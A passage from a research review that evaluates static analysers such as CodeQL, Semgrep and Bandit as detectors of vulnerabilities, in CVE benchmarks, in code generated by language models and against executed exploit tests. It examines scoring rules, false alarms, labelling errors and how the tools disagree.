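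The largest recent test used a much looser scoring rule, and the tools performed poorly. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) used 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 fixed C and C++ cases, dated from 2016 to 2025, from 1,116 projects. It tested three releases each of CodeQL and Infer, and one configuration of Semgrep with 170 rules, counting findings only from the 61 of those rules rated "warning" or higher. A case counted as flagged if the tool reported any security finding in the files that the fix had changed, even one unrelated to the known vulnerability.

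| Tool | Vulnerable cases flagged | Fixed cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL 2.7.3 (2021) | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL 2.20.0 (2024) | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| CodeQL 2.25.2 (2026) | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer 1.1.0 (2021) | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Infer 1.2.0 (2024) | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer 1.3.0 (2026) | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep 1.161.0 | 46.5% | 47.9% |

Only Infer 1.2.0 flagged vulnerable code noticeably more often than fixed code. For the other six analysers, J is very close to zero, so under this scoring rule an alert does not help distinguish the vulnerable version of a case from the repaired one.

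F1, a common summary score that combines precision and recall, hides this. It rose from 0.12 to 0.29 between the oldest and newest CodeQL releases (2021 and 2026), but the newer release flagged 1,376 more fixed cases as well as 1,356 more vulnerable ones. With equal numbers of vulnerable and fixed cases, a tool that flagged everything would get an F1 of 0.67, above Semgrep's 0.48, the best in the study.

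In one case from HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, CodeQL 2.20.0 flagged a line that checks for numeric overflow. The developers fixed the vulnerability by rejecting requests with an empty length header and did not change the flagged line. CodeQL therefore raised the same alert before and after the fix. The scoring rule counted the first alert as a correct detection and the second as a false positive, although neither concerned the vulnerability. Tang and colleagues examined the cases behind the largest falls in score over time and found that only 6 of 39 CodeQL findings and 2 of 620 Infer findings included a line that the fix had changed.

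These results show that most alerts in a large file concern something other than its one labelled vulnerability, not that the analysers flag code at random. The comparison is also flawed, because in 11 of the 20 Semgrep groups that Tang and colleagues inspected, the vulnerable and fixed versions had been scored on entirely different files. The Python comparison in *PyFlow* required the right type and the right method, and CodeQL and Semgrep both had a J of nearly 0.2 there. At least part of the contrast probably comes from the scoring, though the languages and rules also differ.

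### Why analysers raise false alarms

Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) investigated these other alerts in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*. They ran CodeQL 2.25.4, with its extended Java security suite of 124 queries, on vulnerable project versions for 167 CVEs in 110 projects. They then reviewed 50 reports from each of the ten queries with the most false positives.

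In 36.6% of the 500 reports, CodeQL had missed a check or constraint that made the code safe. One report was about a web request that could delete a folder from the database server Apache Jena. The program first looked up the requested name in its list of datasets, then confirmed that the folder existed and was not a link to somewhere else, so an attacker could not choose what to delete.

In another 29.4%, the code ran somewhere harmless, such as a test or an offline tool. A further 27.6% involved people or data that the project had reason to trust. In Apache Kylin, a data analysis program, CodeQL correctly reported that a value from a web request determines where a file is copied, but only an administrator can make that request. The remaining 6.4% came from errors about locks and from operations that were less dangerous than the query assumed.

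These percentages describe the sample better than they describe CodeQL's full output, because each query contributed 50 reports even though the log injection query alone produced about 60% of the 19,456 false alerts. Still, more than half of the reviewed reports were false because of where the code ran or whom the project trusted. In these reports, CodeQL had usually found the pattern its query specified. Whether they count as errors depends on which of the four earlier questions the researcher is asking.

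Sajadi and colleagues then modified the queries to suppress false positives with the causes they had found. The new versions removed 409 of the 500 reviewed false positives (81.8%), but only 15.8% of reports in the full dataset. Some of the changes generalised well. Half of the reviewed reports about unreleased locks were false because the code released the lock in a cleanup step, and a filter for that step removed 49% of all lock reports. The filter for administrator-only code relied on lists of methods the researchers had already reviewed. It removed 88% of the reviewed reports it targeted, but only 2.7% of all reports it was applied to.

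The original queries also missed most vulnerabilities, detecting only 7 of the 81 they applied to. These were CodeQL's ten noisiest queries, so the result is not an estimate of CodeQL's overall recall, but it does show that noisy queries aren't necessarily sensitive.

The number of false alarms depends heavily on the setup. In *Memoir*, Guan, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran CodeQL on the same collection of Java projects and got 865 alerts in total, 95.66% of them false positives. Different queries probably explain most of the difference, since log injection alone accounted for 11,613 of Sajadi and colleagues' alerts. The percentage is hard to interpret outside this kind of benchmark. If a project has one known vulnerability, even an excellent tool can raise only a few alerts that match it, and any others count as false positives unless somebody investigates them.

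An analyser can flag a vulnerable function without detecting the vulnerability. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024) tested analysers on 815 commits that had introduced vulnerabilities into C and C++ projects. According to Sajadi and colleagues' summary, many warnings in the vulnerable functions were irrelevant to the vulnerabilities.

### Errors in the labels

Reference labels from CVE records contain mistakes. Tang and colleagues found 256 of their 20,000 records labelled both vulnerable and fixed. This happens when developers need several commits to fix one vulnerability, because an intermediate version is the "fixed" version for one commit and the "vulnerable" version for the next. Marquer and colleagues started with 134 records and discarded 26 after reading them. Seventeen were in languages other than Python. Of the 117 Python records, they discarded nine: six were duplicates,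 two had fixes that only added a procedure nothing else called, and one pointed to the wrong commit. Those nine were about 8% of the Python records, and a study that used the dataset automatically would have included them.

In C, build settings can remove vulnerable code from a file before compilation, so an analyser that follows the build never examines it. Lipp and colleagues checked for this and left out six vulnerabilities that they could not find in the compiled programs. Including them would have added six misses to the count for every analyser that follows the build.

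The label "fixed" causes a bigger problem, because it means only that one vulnerability is gone. If the file contains another, a tool that correctly reports it is marked as giving a false positive. To avoid this, Sajadi and colleagues read the sampled reports and excluded any that looked like plausible vulnerabilities, which is practical for 500 reports but not for 20,000 cases. False positive rates from large automatic comparisons therefore probably overstate how often a tool flags secure code.

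The right label can depend on code outside the function, as with the earlier function that ran a backup script. In the Kylin example, a short method called `backupAndDeleteKeytab` copies the file, while the administrator check is attached to a different method that calls it. A labeller who sees only `backupAndDeleteKeytab` cannot know about the check, and a detector given the same fragment would have to guess whether the benchmark assumes that untrusted users can reach the method.

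### From real projects to short generated programs

Generated programs in insecurity studies are often short, stand alone and answer a prompt built around one CWE. In these respects they resemble a synthetic suite more than OpenSSL, so analysers may well have higher recall on them than on CVEs. Earlier use of analysers may also lower recall on CVEs. Lipp and colleagues cite a survey in which 77% of 168,214 open-source projects used at least one static analyser. Developers in those projects have had the chance to fix what their tools can find, so the vulnerabilities that reach the CVE catalogue are disproportionately the ones that tools miss, whereas a model's first draft has not been filtered in this way.

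The synthetic programs in *PyFlow* are the closest match to the code this report covers, since a language model wrote them. But each of the 120 vulnerable programs contains a deliberate flaw from one of six common categories, and flaws that a model introduces by accident may be harder to recognise. Tools that depend on context can also miss flaws in short programs. CodeQL, for example, cannot report an injection flaw in a function that contains no web request. The 40.8% recall of CodeQL 2.20.0 on complete programs may therefore overstate its recall on isolated functions.

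False alarms change more than recall does between real projects and short generated programs. Some causes remain, since an analyser that doesn't recognise `int()` as a sanitiser will wrongly flag `show_message` wherever it appears, even in a 20-line program. But more than half of Sajadi's sample came down to where the code runs and whom the project trusts, and when there is no project, the researcher has to supply that context. If the researcher assumes that all function arguments come from an attacker, many reports that a reviewer would dismiss in a real project become correct by definition. A false positive rate measured on Apache projects is therefore a poor guide to the rate on generated functions, unless both studies make the same assumptions about attackers.

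Silent failures do carry over to generated code, which is at least as prone to them because models sometimes produce incomplete programs or fragments that don't compile. In Tang's study, 79% of Semgrep's cases came with warnings about parsing errors or timeouts, even though every run reported success. An analyser that cannot parse a program may find nothing in it, and a script that counts findings will then record the program as secure. A study can guard against this by separately counting the programs that the analyser could not parse.

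The scoring problem also carries over, and the single-CWE design only partly solves it. Counting any alert means that an unrelated one can pass for a correct detection, as happened with HAProxy, while counting only alerts for the target CWE ignores every other weakness in the program. A better check, borrowed from the paired design of the CVE benchmarks, is to repair the known flaw in a sample of generated programs and run the analyser again. Bandit's alert for `show_user` disappears once the query is parameterised. Its alert for `show_message` remains after the missing permission check is added, so that alert did not concern the flaw.

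## Several static analysers run on the same generated code

Benchmarks of known vulnerabilities give only indirect evidence of how analysers behave on code written by a language model. Several teams have measured this directly by running two or more analysers on the same generated programs, and some have also labelled programs by hand.

### Semgrep and CodeQL against human labels

Firouzi and Ghafari used two public sets of Python tasks in which each task targets one CWE. They kept the 108 tasks whose CWE appears in MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses and took ten programs for each, 1,080 in total. GPT-4o had drafted each program, criticised the draft and then revised it. Reviewers checked each program only for its target CWE and found it in 39% of them. Some programs labelled "secure" may therefore contain other weaknesses.

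Semgrep flagged 40% of the programs and CodeQL flagged 20%. Semgrep had a recall of 54% and a precision of 52%, while CodeQL had a recall of 34% and a precision of 67%. Since 39% of the programs were insecure, the false positive rates work out to about 32% for Semgrep and 11% for CodeQL.

Firouzi and Ghafari state that 65% of Semgrep's labels and 61% of CodeQL's matched the human labels. However, the recall and precision they report imply about 63% for Semgrep and 68% for CodeQL, which reverses the order of the two tools. Either way, the tools did not do much better than a detector that called every program secure, which would have been right 61% of the time.

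The tools also miss many of the same programs. Firouzi and Ghafari report a recall of 30% and a precision of 76% when a program counts as insecure only if both tools flag it. So of roughly 421 insecure programs, both tools caught about 126, Semgrep alone caught about 101, CodeQL alone caught about 17 and neither caught the other 177. If the tools' misses had been independent, both would have missed only about 128. CodeQL adds very little to Semgrep on these tasks, and about a quarter of the programs that both tools flag have a human label of secure.

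Both tools missed a program that redirects the visitor to another page, and GPT-4o often proposed this program as secure. A pattern in the code is supposed to restrict redirects to `example.com`, but it may accept `example.com@evil.com`. Browsers treat the part before the `@` as a user name, so the visitor would end up at `evil.com`. To flag the program, an analyser would have to detect that this pattern is too weak.

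### Five detectors on one sample

Dai and colleagues compared more detectors, but with far fewer human labels. They tested four methods of making models write safer code (SVEN, SafeCoder, CodeGuard+ and PromSec) on two sets of more than 1,100 Python tasks each. The first, BigCodeBench, is a general programming benchmark. The second, SecCodePLT+, is a set of security tasks to which they added tests of whether the code works. They scanned the generated programs with CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit.

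On the 1,140 BigCodeBench programs generated by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with SafeCoder, CodeQL flagged 14 (a security score of 98.8%), Bearer flagged 395 (65.4%) and Bandit flagged 287 (74.8%). Depending on which result they saw, a reader could conclude that the model almost never writes insecure code or that it does so about a third of the time.

The tools also disagreed about whether hardening helped. The table gives insecurity rates on BigCodeBench before and after PromSec.

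| Detector | GPT-3.5-Turbo, before | GPT-3.5-Turbo, after | GPT-4o, before | GPT-4o, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Bearer | 35.5% | 26.8% | 36.1% | 31.4% |
| Bandit | 24.6% | 15.4% | 25.2% | 25.5% |

For GPT-4o, Bearer shows an improvement of almost 5 points, Bandit shows a very slight decline, and CodeQL shows no change. On SecCodePLT+, DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral were both less secure after PromSec according to Bearer, but more secure according to Bandit. That Bandit result deserves less weight because PromSec can use Bandit to determine when to stop rewriting a program.

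CodeQL's scores are so close to 100% that no method can show much gain. A broken installation is unlikely to be the cause, because Dai and colleagues reproduced the CodeQL results originally published for these methods, using the original test sets. A more likely explanation is that BigCodeBench asks for single functions, which often contain no source for CodeQL to trace.

Dai and colleagues manually checked a random sample of programs that a SVEN-trained Mistral-7B had written for SecCodePLT+, to find out which tool was most accurate. They also asked two language models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, to judge the same programs. The paper gives the sample size as 44, but each detector's published counts add up to 42, so the percentages below use 42.

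| Detector | Programs flagged | Insecurity rate | Recall | False positive rate | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual review | 21 | 50% | – | – | – |
| CodeQL | 2 | 5% | 10% | 0% | 55% |
| Bearer | 15 | 36% | 43% | 29% | 57% |
| Bandit | 5 | 12% | 14% | 10% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38 | 90% | 95% | 86% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The five detectors differ mainly in how readily they flag a program. Their reported rates of insecure code range from 5% to 100%, yet all of them are right between 50% and 57% of the time. Llama flagged every program, so its results can't distinguish secure code from insecure code. Qwen was nearly as indiscriminate, and it reported that one program leaked sensitive data through its logs when the program did no logging. Dai and colleagues put the language models' false positive rate at "nearly 50%", but that is the share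 of all programs they wrongly flagged. Qwen wrongly flagged 86% of the secure programs, and Llama 100%.

The sample is too small to rank the detectors. With 21 insecure programs, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 1% to 30% for CodeQL and 22% to 66% for Bearer. None of the five detectors flagged insecure programs significantly more often than secure ones. But 19 of the 40 programs CodeQL passed were insecure, so its near-perfect scores on this benchmark can't be taken at face value.

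### Why the tools disagree

The simplest reason analysers disagree is that one lacks a rule another has. In May 2026, Cocenzo and Bento's *Security by Default?* scanned 630 web components in Python, JavaScript and PHP, generated by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It used CodeQL 2.25.3, Semgrep Pro 1.161.0 and the free Community edition of SonarQube (version 26.4). Semgrep reported 155 injection findings and CodeQL reported 559, even though CodeQL doesn't support PHP and so scanned only the Python and JavaScript. SonarQube's free edition, which has no taint analysis, reported none.

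A tool can also have good rules for one language and poor ones for another. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) used CodeQL on programs in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. CodeQL missed some weaknesses in the Go programs, so its results alone would have made Go look safer than it was. The researchers wrote a script to search the Go code for path traversal, weak hashing and unsafe deserialisation, and the first author then checked all the programs by hand.

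Tools also attach different CWE numbers to the same code. Cocenzo and Bento's prompts cover six CWEs, including CWE-20 (improper input validation). CodeQL used that label far more than any other, but Semgrep never used it. A study that counted only CWE-20 would get hundreds of findings from CodeQL and none from Semgrep, even if both had flagged the same lines.

A tool can also label one finding with several CWEs. In *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) had ten models write C and C++ programs for 84 prompts and counted how many distinct CWEs each tool found. CodeQL, with its extended security queries, found 37, Snyk Code found 10 and Meta's CodeShield found 3. But four of CodeQL's 37, all concerning file paths, have the same count as each other for every model, most likely because a single rule carries all four labels. A count of distinct CWEs thus depends partly on how many labels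 a tool's developers gave each rule.

These labels can change a study's conclusion. Cocenzo and Bento compared ordinary prompts with self-critique, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own code. For Claude's Python programs, CodeQL's total findings almost tripled under self-critique, mainly because findings labelled CWE-20 rose from 44 to 163. Yet CodeQL flagged 30 of the 35 programs in both conditions, and Semgrep's count of flagged programs fell from 29 to 16. Self-critique therefore made the code much worse by CodeQL's total findings, made no difference by CodeQL's count of flagged programs, and nearly halved the insecurity rate by Semgrep's count. Cocenzo and Bento did not check the findings by hand, and they note that self-critique tends to produce longer programs, which give an analyser more to flag.

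Filtering by severity also affects the tools' counts differently. On a ten-point scale, Semgrep's findings in Claude's Python programs averaged 4.9 under ordinary prompts, and CodeQL's averaged 7.7. A researcher who counted only findings rated 7 or higher would probably discard most of Semgrep's and keep most of CodeQL's. Researchers also have to choose how to convert the ratings to a common scale, because the tools label severity differently. Cocenzo and Bento, for instance, converted SonarQube's "Critical" to "High" because SonarQube has a level above "Critical".

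Results also depend on the analyser's version and configuration. In the study by Tang and colleagues, newer CodeQL releases flagged far more code than older ones. Cocenzo and Bento had to leave out one CodeQL query, about untrusted data passed to external APIs, because it wouldn't run on their system. Two studies that name CodeQL as their detector may therefore have applied quite different rules.

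Finally, some tools can't analyse incomplete programs. CodeQL had to compile the C and C++ code that Shahid and colleagues collected, so it skipped every file with a syntax error or an unavailable library. This affects comparisons between prompts. When they told Llama 2 to write secure code, it produced code for only 62 of the 84 prompts, down from 83, and CodeQL's findings of unchecked return values fell from six to zero. The drop may reflect safer code or just less code that CodeQL could analyse. Across all ten models, the security prompt reduced the number of distinct CWEs that CodeQL found from 37 to 29 but raised Snyk's count from 10 to 12.

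Low agreement is unsurprising with so many causes, but the published figures need care. Cocenzo and Bento report a kappa of −0.28 among their three tools on Python and JavaScript, which is worse than chance. They attribute most of the disagreement to SonarQube. Semgrep and CodeQL agreed on 69% of programs, with a kappa of 0.16. They report that Semgrep and SonarQube agreed on only 16%, which can't be right for the whole collection. Semgrep flagged about half of the 630 programs, and SonarQube made only 85 findings in total, so at least 37% of the programs must have passed both tools. Perhaps the calculation left out programs that no tool flagged, which would remove many cases where the tools agreed and lower every kappa. Firouzi and Ghafari's published figures imply that Semgrep and CodeQL agreed on about 70% of programs in their data, with a kappa of about 0.33.

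### Any flag, a majority or all

A study that uses several analysers has to combine their verdicts into one. It usually counts a program as insecure if any tool flags it, if most do, or if all do. Firouzi and Ghafari's figures let us calculate how the strictest and loosest of these rules would have changed their result. Human reviewers put the rate of insecure programs at 39%.

| Rule | Reported insecurity rate | Recall | False positive rate | Youden's J |
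|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL alone | 20% | 34% | 11% | 0.23 |
| Semgrep alone | 40% | 54% | 32% | 0.22 |
| Either tool flags | 45% | 58% | 37% | 0.21 |
| Both tools flag | 15% | 30% | 6% | 0.24 |

The choice of rule changes the reported rate by a factor of three but barely changes J, so a true gap between models would shrink about equally under all four rules. Requiring both tools to agree removes most of the false alarms but also loses many correct detections, while accepting a report from either tool keeps more correct detections but adds false alarms. Neither rule adds much information, because CodeQL catches very few of the programs Semgrep misses.

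The range can be even wider with three tools. CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit flagged 1%, 35% and 25% of the same Qwen programs as insecure. Counting a program as insecure if any tool flags it could give a rate between 35% and 61%, depending on how much the tools overlap. A majority vote could give at most 26%, because any two of the tools include CodeQL or Bandit. Requiring all three to flag a program could give at most 1%.

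The any-flag rule suits researchers who worry most about missed vulnerabilities. Dai and colleagues used it for their main results but left out the two language models because of their false alarms. By this rule, about 38% of GPT-4o's working BigCodeBench programs were insecure. Other teams add human reviewers. Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed papers from 2025 and describe one that marked a program insecure if CodeQL, Bandit or a human reviewer flagged it, and another whose reviewers examined the tools' warnings and discarded the false ones. The second approach can't correct for missed vulnerabilities, because nobody checks the programs that the tools passed. If reviewers had removed every false alarm from the combined output of Semgrep and CodeQL in the table above, the measured rate would have dropped from 45% to about 23%, well below the true 39%.

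Requiring more tools to agree suits researchers who worry most about false alarms, but it depends on every tool being able to find the flaw. A tool with no rules for that flaw will never flag it, so its result always counts as "secure". If Cocenzo and Bento had required all three tools to agree on an injection flaw, the rate would have been zero because SonarQube flagged none. A majority vote would have required both Semgrep and CodeQL to flag the flaw.

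### A majority vote on real bug fixes

In *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?*, Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) studied fixes that Llama 3.3 70B wrote for about 21,000 issues in SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source Python projects. The model had access to the files that the developers had changed in their own fixes. The researchers scanned each file before and after the model's change with Semgrep, CodeQL and Bandit, and counted a new vulnerability only if at least two of the tools detected it in the same file. They say they prioritised precision over recall because there were too many fixes to review by hand.

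Their headline result is that the model introduced 185 new vulnerabilities and the developers 20, a ratio of about nine to one. However, the 185 is a count of files, and the developers' 20 vulnerabilities were in 17 files, so the ratio for files is nearly 11 to one. Results differ widely between the tools.

| Detector | Llama 3.3 | Developers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 323 | 9 | 36 |
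| CodeQL | 62 | 41 | 1.5 |
| Bandit | 1,055 | 1,348 | 0.8 |
| At least two of three (files) | 185 | 17 | 11 |

According to Bandit alone, the developers' fixes were slightly worse than the model's. (The Bandit totals in the paper's text don't match those in its table.) Sajadi and colleagues conclude that most of Bandit's findings were false positives. Test code may be one source, because developers often add tests when they fix a bug, and Bandit flags every `assert` statement, which Python tests use constantly.

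The vote removes that noise, but it doesn't combine three independent results. CodeQL made only 62 findings in the model's fixes, so at least 123 of the 185 files passed the vote because Semgrep and Bandit agreed. As Lunghi and colleagues noted, those two tools share some rules, including one for `eval`, a function that runs text as code. Flaws of that type were the second most common in the model's fixes, with 54 cases, and for these the second vote may add little to the first.

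The result may still be right. In one fix for the quantum computing library Qiskit, the developers strictly checked text from users, while the model passed it to `eval` without proper checks. A model that often uses `eval` is a real concern, and the results from every detector except Bandit are in the same direction. But the size of the gap depends mostly on Semgrep, and the same code can produce estimates anywhere between 1.5 and 36.

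Agreement between pattern-matching tools is also better evidence that a risky pattern is present than that anyone can exploit it. OpenHands, an AI agent that the researchers also tested, replaced part of the web framework Django with handwritten SQL. Bandit and Semgrep both flagged the result as SQL injection because it inserts field names directly into the query. To exploit this, an attacker would have to control those names, which the programmer normally chooses in a Django project.

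Voting also doesn't settle whether to count files or issues. OpenHands produced 195 flagged files on the 2,294 issues in SWE-bench's test set, compared with three for the agent AutoCodeRover and two for Honeycomb. Of the 195, 47 were tests or scripts for reproducing a bug. The other 148 came from 15 issues, and three of those issues accounted for 124. In one of the three, OpenHands produced a change more than 500,000 lines long. OpenHands looks about 50 to 75 times worse than the other agents when the 148 files are counted individually, but counting by issue gives it 15 insecure fixes against their three and two.

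### One analyser with rules written for the tasks

Instead of adding more tools, researchers can adapt one to the benchmark. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ways of changing a small part of a model's parameters so that it writes safer code. They relied mainly on CodeQL, with 41 rules for 53 prompts in Python, C and C++. Of these rules, 29 were official and 12 came from earlier studies, which wrote them for particular scenarios in the benchmark. The researchers who built the original benchmark had inspected the queries by hand and reported one false positive and one false negative to the CodeQL team, which fixed both.

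This design removes several causes of disagreement described above. Each prompt includes the surrounding declarations and function signature so that completions can compile, and Sun and colleagues discarded completions that didn't. For each prompt, they ran only the queries for the CWE it targets, so an unrelated finding can't count as a detection. A missing rule is also less likely, because researchers wrote extra rules where the official set was inadequate.

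Sun and colleagues then checked 40 outputs by hand, including 20 that CodeQL had flagged, and agreed with CodeQL on 37. In the one false positive, CodeQL warned of an impossible overflow in a C program that wrote a number between 0 and 1, with two decimal places, into a 100-character buffer. The paper describes one pattern behind the two false negatives, in which a program requests memory and uses it without checking that the request succeeded.

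From these counts, they report a precision of 95% and a recall of 90.5%, far above CodeQL's 34% recall in Firouzi and Ghafari's study. The 90.5% is probably too high because the sample contains equal numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs, unlike the full collection. Suppose CodeQL flags 25% of all outputs, which is within the usual range in this study. If 95% of those are insecure, correctly flagged outputs make up about 24% of the total. If 10% of the unflagged outputs are also insecure, as in the sample (2 of 20), they add another 7.5 percentage points. Recall is then about 76%, and the true insecurity rate is about 31% instead of the reported 25%.

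Twenty unflagged outputs also leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the share that are insecure runs from about 1% to 32%, so recall could be anywhere from roughly 50% to 96%. Even the low end is higher than CodeQL's recall in either of the studies with human labels described above. The programs, languages and reviewers differ, so the rules can't account for the whole difference, but the comparison suggests that a well-fitted tool can be more useful than a second or third general one.

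Checking only for the target CWE leaves other weaknesses uncounted. Rules written for a known scenario may also miss a flaw that a newer model introduces in an unfamiliar way. Sun and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison on the benchmark published with CodeGuard+, which has 91 prompts covering 34 CWEs and counts a program as insecure if either CodeQL or SonarQube flags it. Their final method still did better than the unmodified models, with an average of 63.9% of programs rated secure, compared with 59.3%.

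## Static analysers checked against executed tests and attacks

The comparisons so far took their reference labels from vulnerability records or from people who read the code. A researcher can also run each generated program, attack it and record what happens. Several benchmarks automate this, and their results are another standard for judging an analyser.

### How executed tests reach a verdict

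*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) describes 28 web applications, such as a forum, a shopping cart and a login page. A model has to write each one in 14 web frameworks, which makes 392 tasks. The prompt specifies which requests the application must accept and what it must return.

The benchmark starts the generated program as a server inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and network. It first runs functional tests, which send ordinary requests and check the replies. An application that fails any of them counts as not working. The benchmark then runs exploits, scripted attacks that cover 3.3 CWEs per application on average. Some exploits use only the server's replies, while others also inspect the container afterwards, for example to look for unencrypted passwords in the database. An application counts as correct and secure if it passes every functional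 test and no exploit succeeds.

One of the applications is a calculator that receives `1 + 2*3` and returns 7. Qwen2.5-72B, with no reminder about security, wrote a version with this central line:

```python
result = str(eval(request.expression))
```

`eval` runs whatever Python code the visitor sends. The exploit sent an expression that runs the system command `whoami`, and the server returned `root`, the name of the administrator account, which showed that a visitor could run commands on the server. The exploit also tries to create a file, `danger.txt`, and checks whether it exists. It has versions for Python, JavaScript, PHP and Ruby.

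*Toward Secure Code Generation* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) presents SecEvalPlus, a benchmark of 140 Python tasks that test single functions. It has ten tasks for each of 14 types of weakness, with an average of 3.8 functional tests and 4.8 security tests per task. A security test typically calls the function with invalid or hostile input and passes only if the function raises an error of an accepted type. In one task, the model writes `find_files(directory)`, which lists the files in a directory. An insecure version puts the directory's name into a shell command, so the input `dir1; rm MyImportantFile.txt` would also delete a file. The test sends an input of this kind and accepts any of three error types. A function that returned an empty list would fail even if it deleted nothing, because the test requires an error.

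A test that checks only return values can miss a flaw. In an example from *DualGauge* (2025), a secure and a vulnerable program both return `None` when an attacker requests a forbidden file, but the vulnerable one opens the file first. The tests in *CWEval* therefore also set time limits to catch inputs that make a program hang, run C programs with a tool that reports invalid memory access, and check whether an attack altered stored data. *CWEval* contrasts these tests with a CodeQL rule for weak checks on web addresses, which caught two insecure functions, missed two slightly different ones, and flagged a secure one.

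### Alerts and test results on the same programs

Lunghi and colleagues compared analysers with such tests. They ran Semgrep with a fixed set of 225 security-audit rules and counted its warnings and errors. They also ran Bandit and counted findings of at least medium severity and confidence. They treated a program as flagged if either tool raised an alert.

The study used three Python benchmarks that were expected to produce different patterns of alerts. Analysers rarely flag solutions to SecEvalPlus. From BaxBench, the study used the 84 Python tasks that need only one file, and the most common alert on these conflicts with the task's requirements. Analysers often flag solutions to RiskyPy, which has no executed security tests, so its labels come from the GPT-5.1 judge.

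The table covers only working programs. It leaves out the smaller Qwen model on BaxBench, which produced 12 working applications. The false positive rates and Youden's J follow from the published figures. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and Qwen2.5-72B ran three times, so their counts include repeated tasks.

| Benchmark | Model | Working programs | Insecure | Flagged | Recall | False positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
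| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 102 | 87.3% | 5.9% | 5.6% | 8% | −0.02 |
| SecEvalPlus | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 347 | 62.0% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 2% | 0.02 |
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-72B | 280 | 81.1% | 5.4% | 5.3% | 6% | 0.00 |
| BaxBench | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 166 | 41.0% | 34.3% | 32.4% | 36% | −0.03 |
| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-72B | 67 | 61.2% | 37.3% | 41.5% | 31% | 0.11 |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53 | 56.6% | 75.5% | 80.0% | 70% | 0.10 |
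| RiskyPy | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 211 | 45.5% | 89.6% | 93.8% | 86% | 0.08 |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-72B | 181 | 58.0% | 76.8% | 81.0% | 71% | 0.10 |

J is about 0.1 at best, so a true gap of 10 points between two models would appear as roughly one point. High recall on RiskyPy doesn't help, because the analysers also flag most of the secure programs. On BaxBench, DeepSeek's flagged applications were exploitable about as often as its working applications overall (38.6% compared with 41.0%).

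The analysers flag almost no code on SecEvalPlus, but they also measure something different from the tests. The simplest answer to the `find_files` task is `return os.listdir(directory)`. `os.listdir` never starts a shell, so nobody can inject a command. If the directory's name is empty, Python raises `FileNotFoundError`, but the test accepts only `ValueError`. If the input is `None`, Python lists the current directory, but the test requires a `TypeError`. The task description mentions only "an appropriate exception". Wang and colleagues describe such negative cases as security cases, so the benchmark probably labels this program insecure. An analyser that correctly reports no injection would then be counted as missing a flaw. The recall of about 5% therefore doesn't mean that analysers overlook 95% of the flaws an attacker could use.

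SecEvalBase, a companion set that Lunghi and colleagues did not use, has a more debatable example. The task is to write `getPickleData(pickled)`, and the only instruction is to return deserialised data. Pickle is Python's own format for stored objects, and loading one from an untrusted source can run code. To pass, the function must reject valid pickles and accept JSON instead. GPT-5 passed all the tests on only 3.5% of SecEvalBase tasks, compared with 37.9% on SecEvalPlus. Requirements that a model could hardly guess may partly explain the gap, though the two sets also differ in other ways.

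### The server-address rule

The BaxBench result has a more specific explanation. As mentioned earlier, the task requires an address that a Semgrep rule flags. That address, `0.0.0.0`, accepts connections from outside the container, and the rule `avoid_app_run_with_bad_host` flags it because it can expose a server that a developer meant to keep private.

```python
app.run(host="0.0.0.0", port=5000)    # required by the task, but flagged
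app.run(host="127.0.0.1", port=5000)  # no alert, but unreachable from outside
```

The rule's name suggests that it matches `app.run`, the usual way to start a server in Flask, one of the three frameworks in the 84 tasks. The counts fit this reading. When Semgrep checked code during generation, the rule interrupted the smaller Qwen model 27 times, and there are 28 Flask tasks. It interrupted the other two models 78 and 82 times over three runs, which together include 84 Flask tasks. Whether BaxBench code triggers an alert may therefore depend mostly on the task's framework, which would explain why alerts reveal so little about exploitability.

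The same rule does more damage when a model acts on it. In Steering, which passes each Semgrep warning to the model during generation, the prompt said to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task. The rule fired in 83 cases where the unguided program had worked, and the models kept the required address in only 4 of them. These are the results for DeepSeek:

| Share of all BaxBench tasks | Without guidance | With Steering |
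|---|---|---|
| Semgrep raises an alert | 34.1% | 3.6% |
| At least one exploit succeeds | 32.1% | 22.2% |
| Application works | 65.9% | 48.0% |
| Application works and no exploit succeeds | 38.9% | 28.6% |

The code in the first two rows seems safer because exploits can't succeed against a server they can't reach. Among the applications that still worked, the exploitable share hardly changed, from 41% to 40%. A developer might not notice the broken address, because the program would run normally on their own machine and fail only after deployment.

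FDSP, an earlier method in which a model reads Bandit's report and tries several fixes, cut the rate of successful exploits to zero for all three models. But at most 2.4% of the applications worked, because FDSP had rewritten the address.

Studies of hardened models need the same check. SafeCoder's original evaluation measured function and security on separate tasks and found much safer code with no loss of function. *CWEval* tested both on the same tasks and found that SafeCoder cut the share of CodeLlama-7B's programs that worked from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share that were both working and secure from 13.8% to 7.4%. Tessa and colleagues likewise found that 37% to 60% of the outputs of hardening methods did not work, and that analysers disproportionately classified the non-working code as secure.

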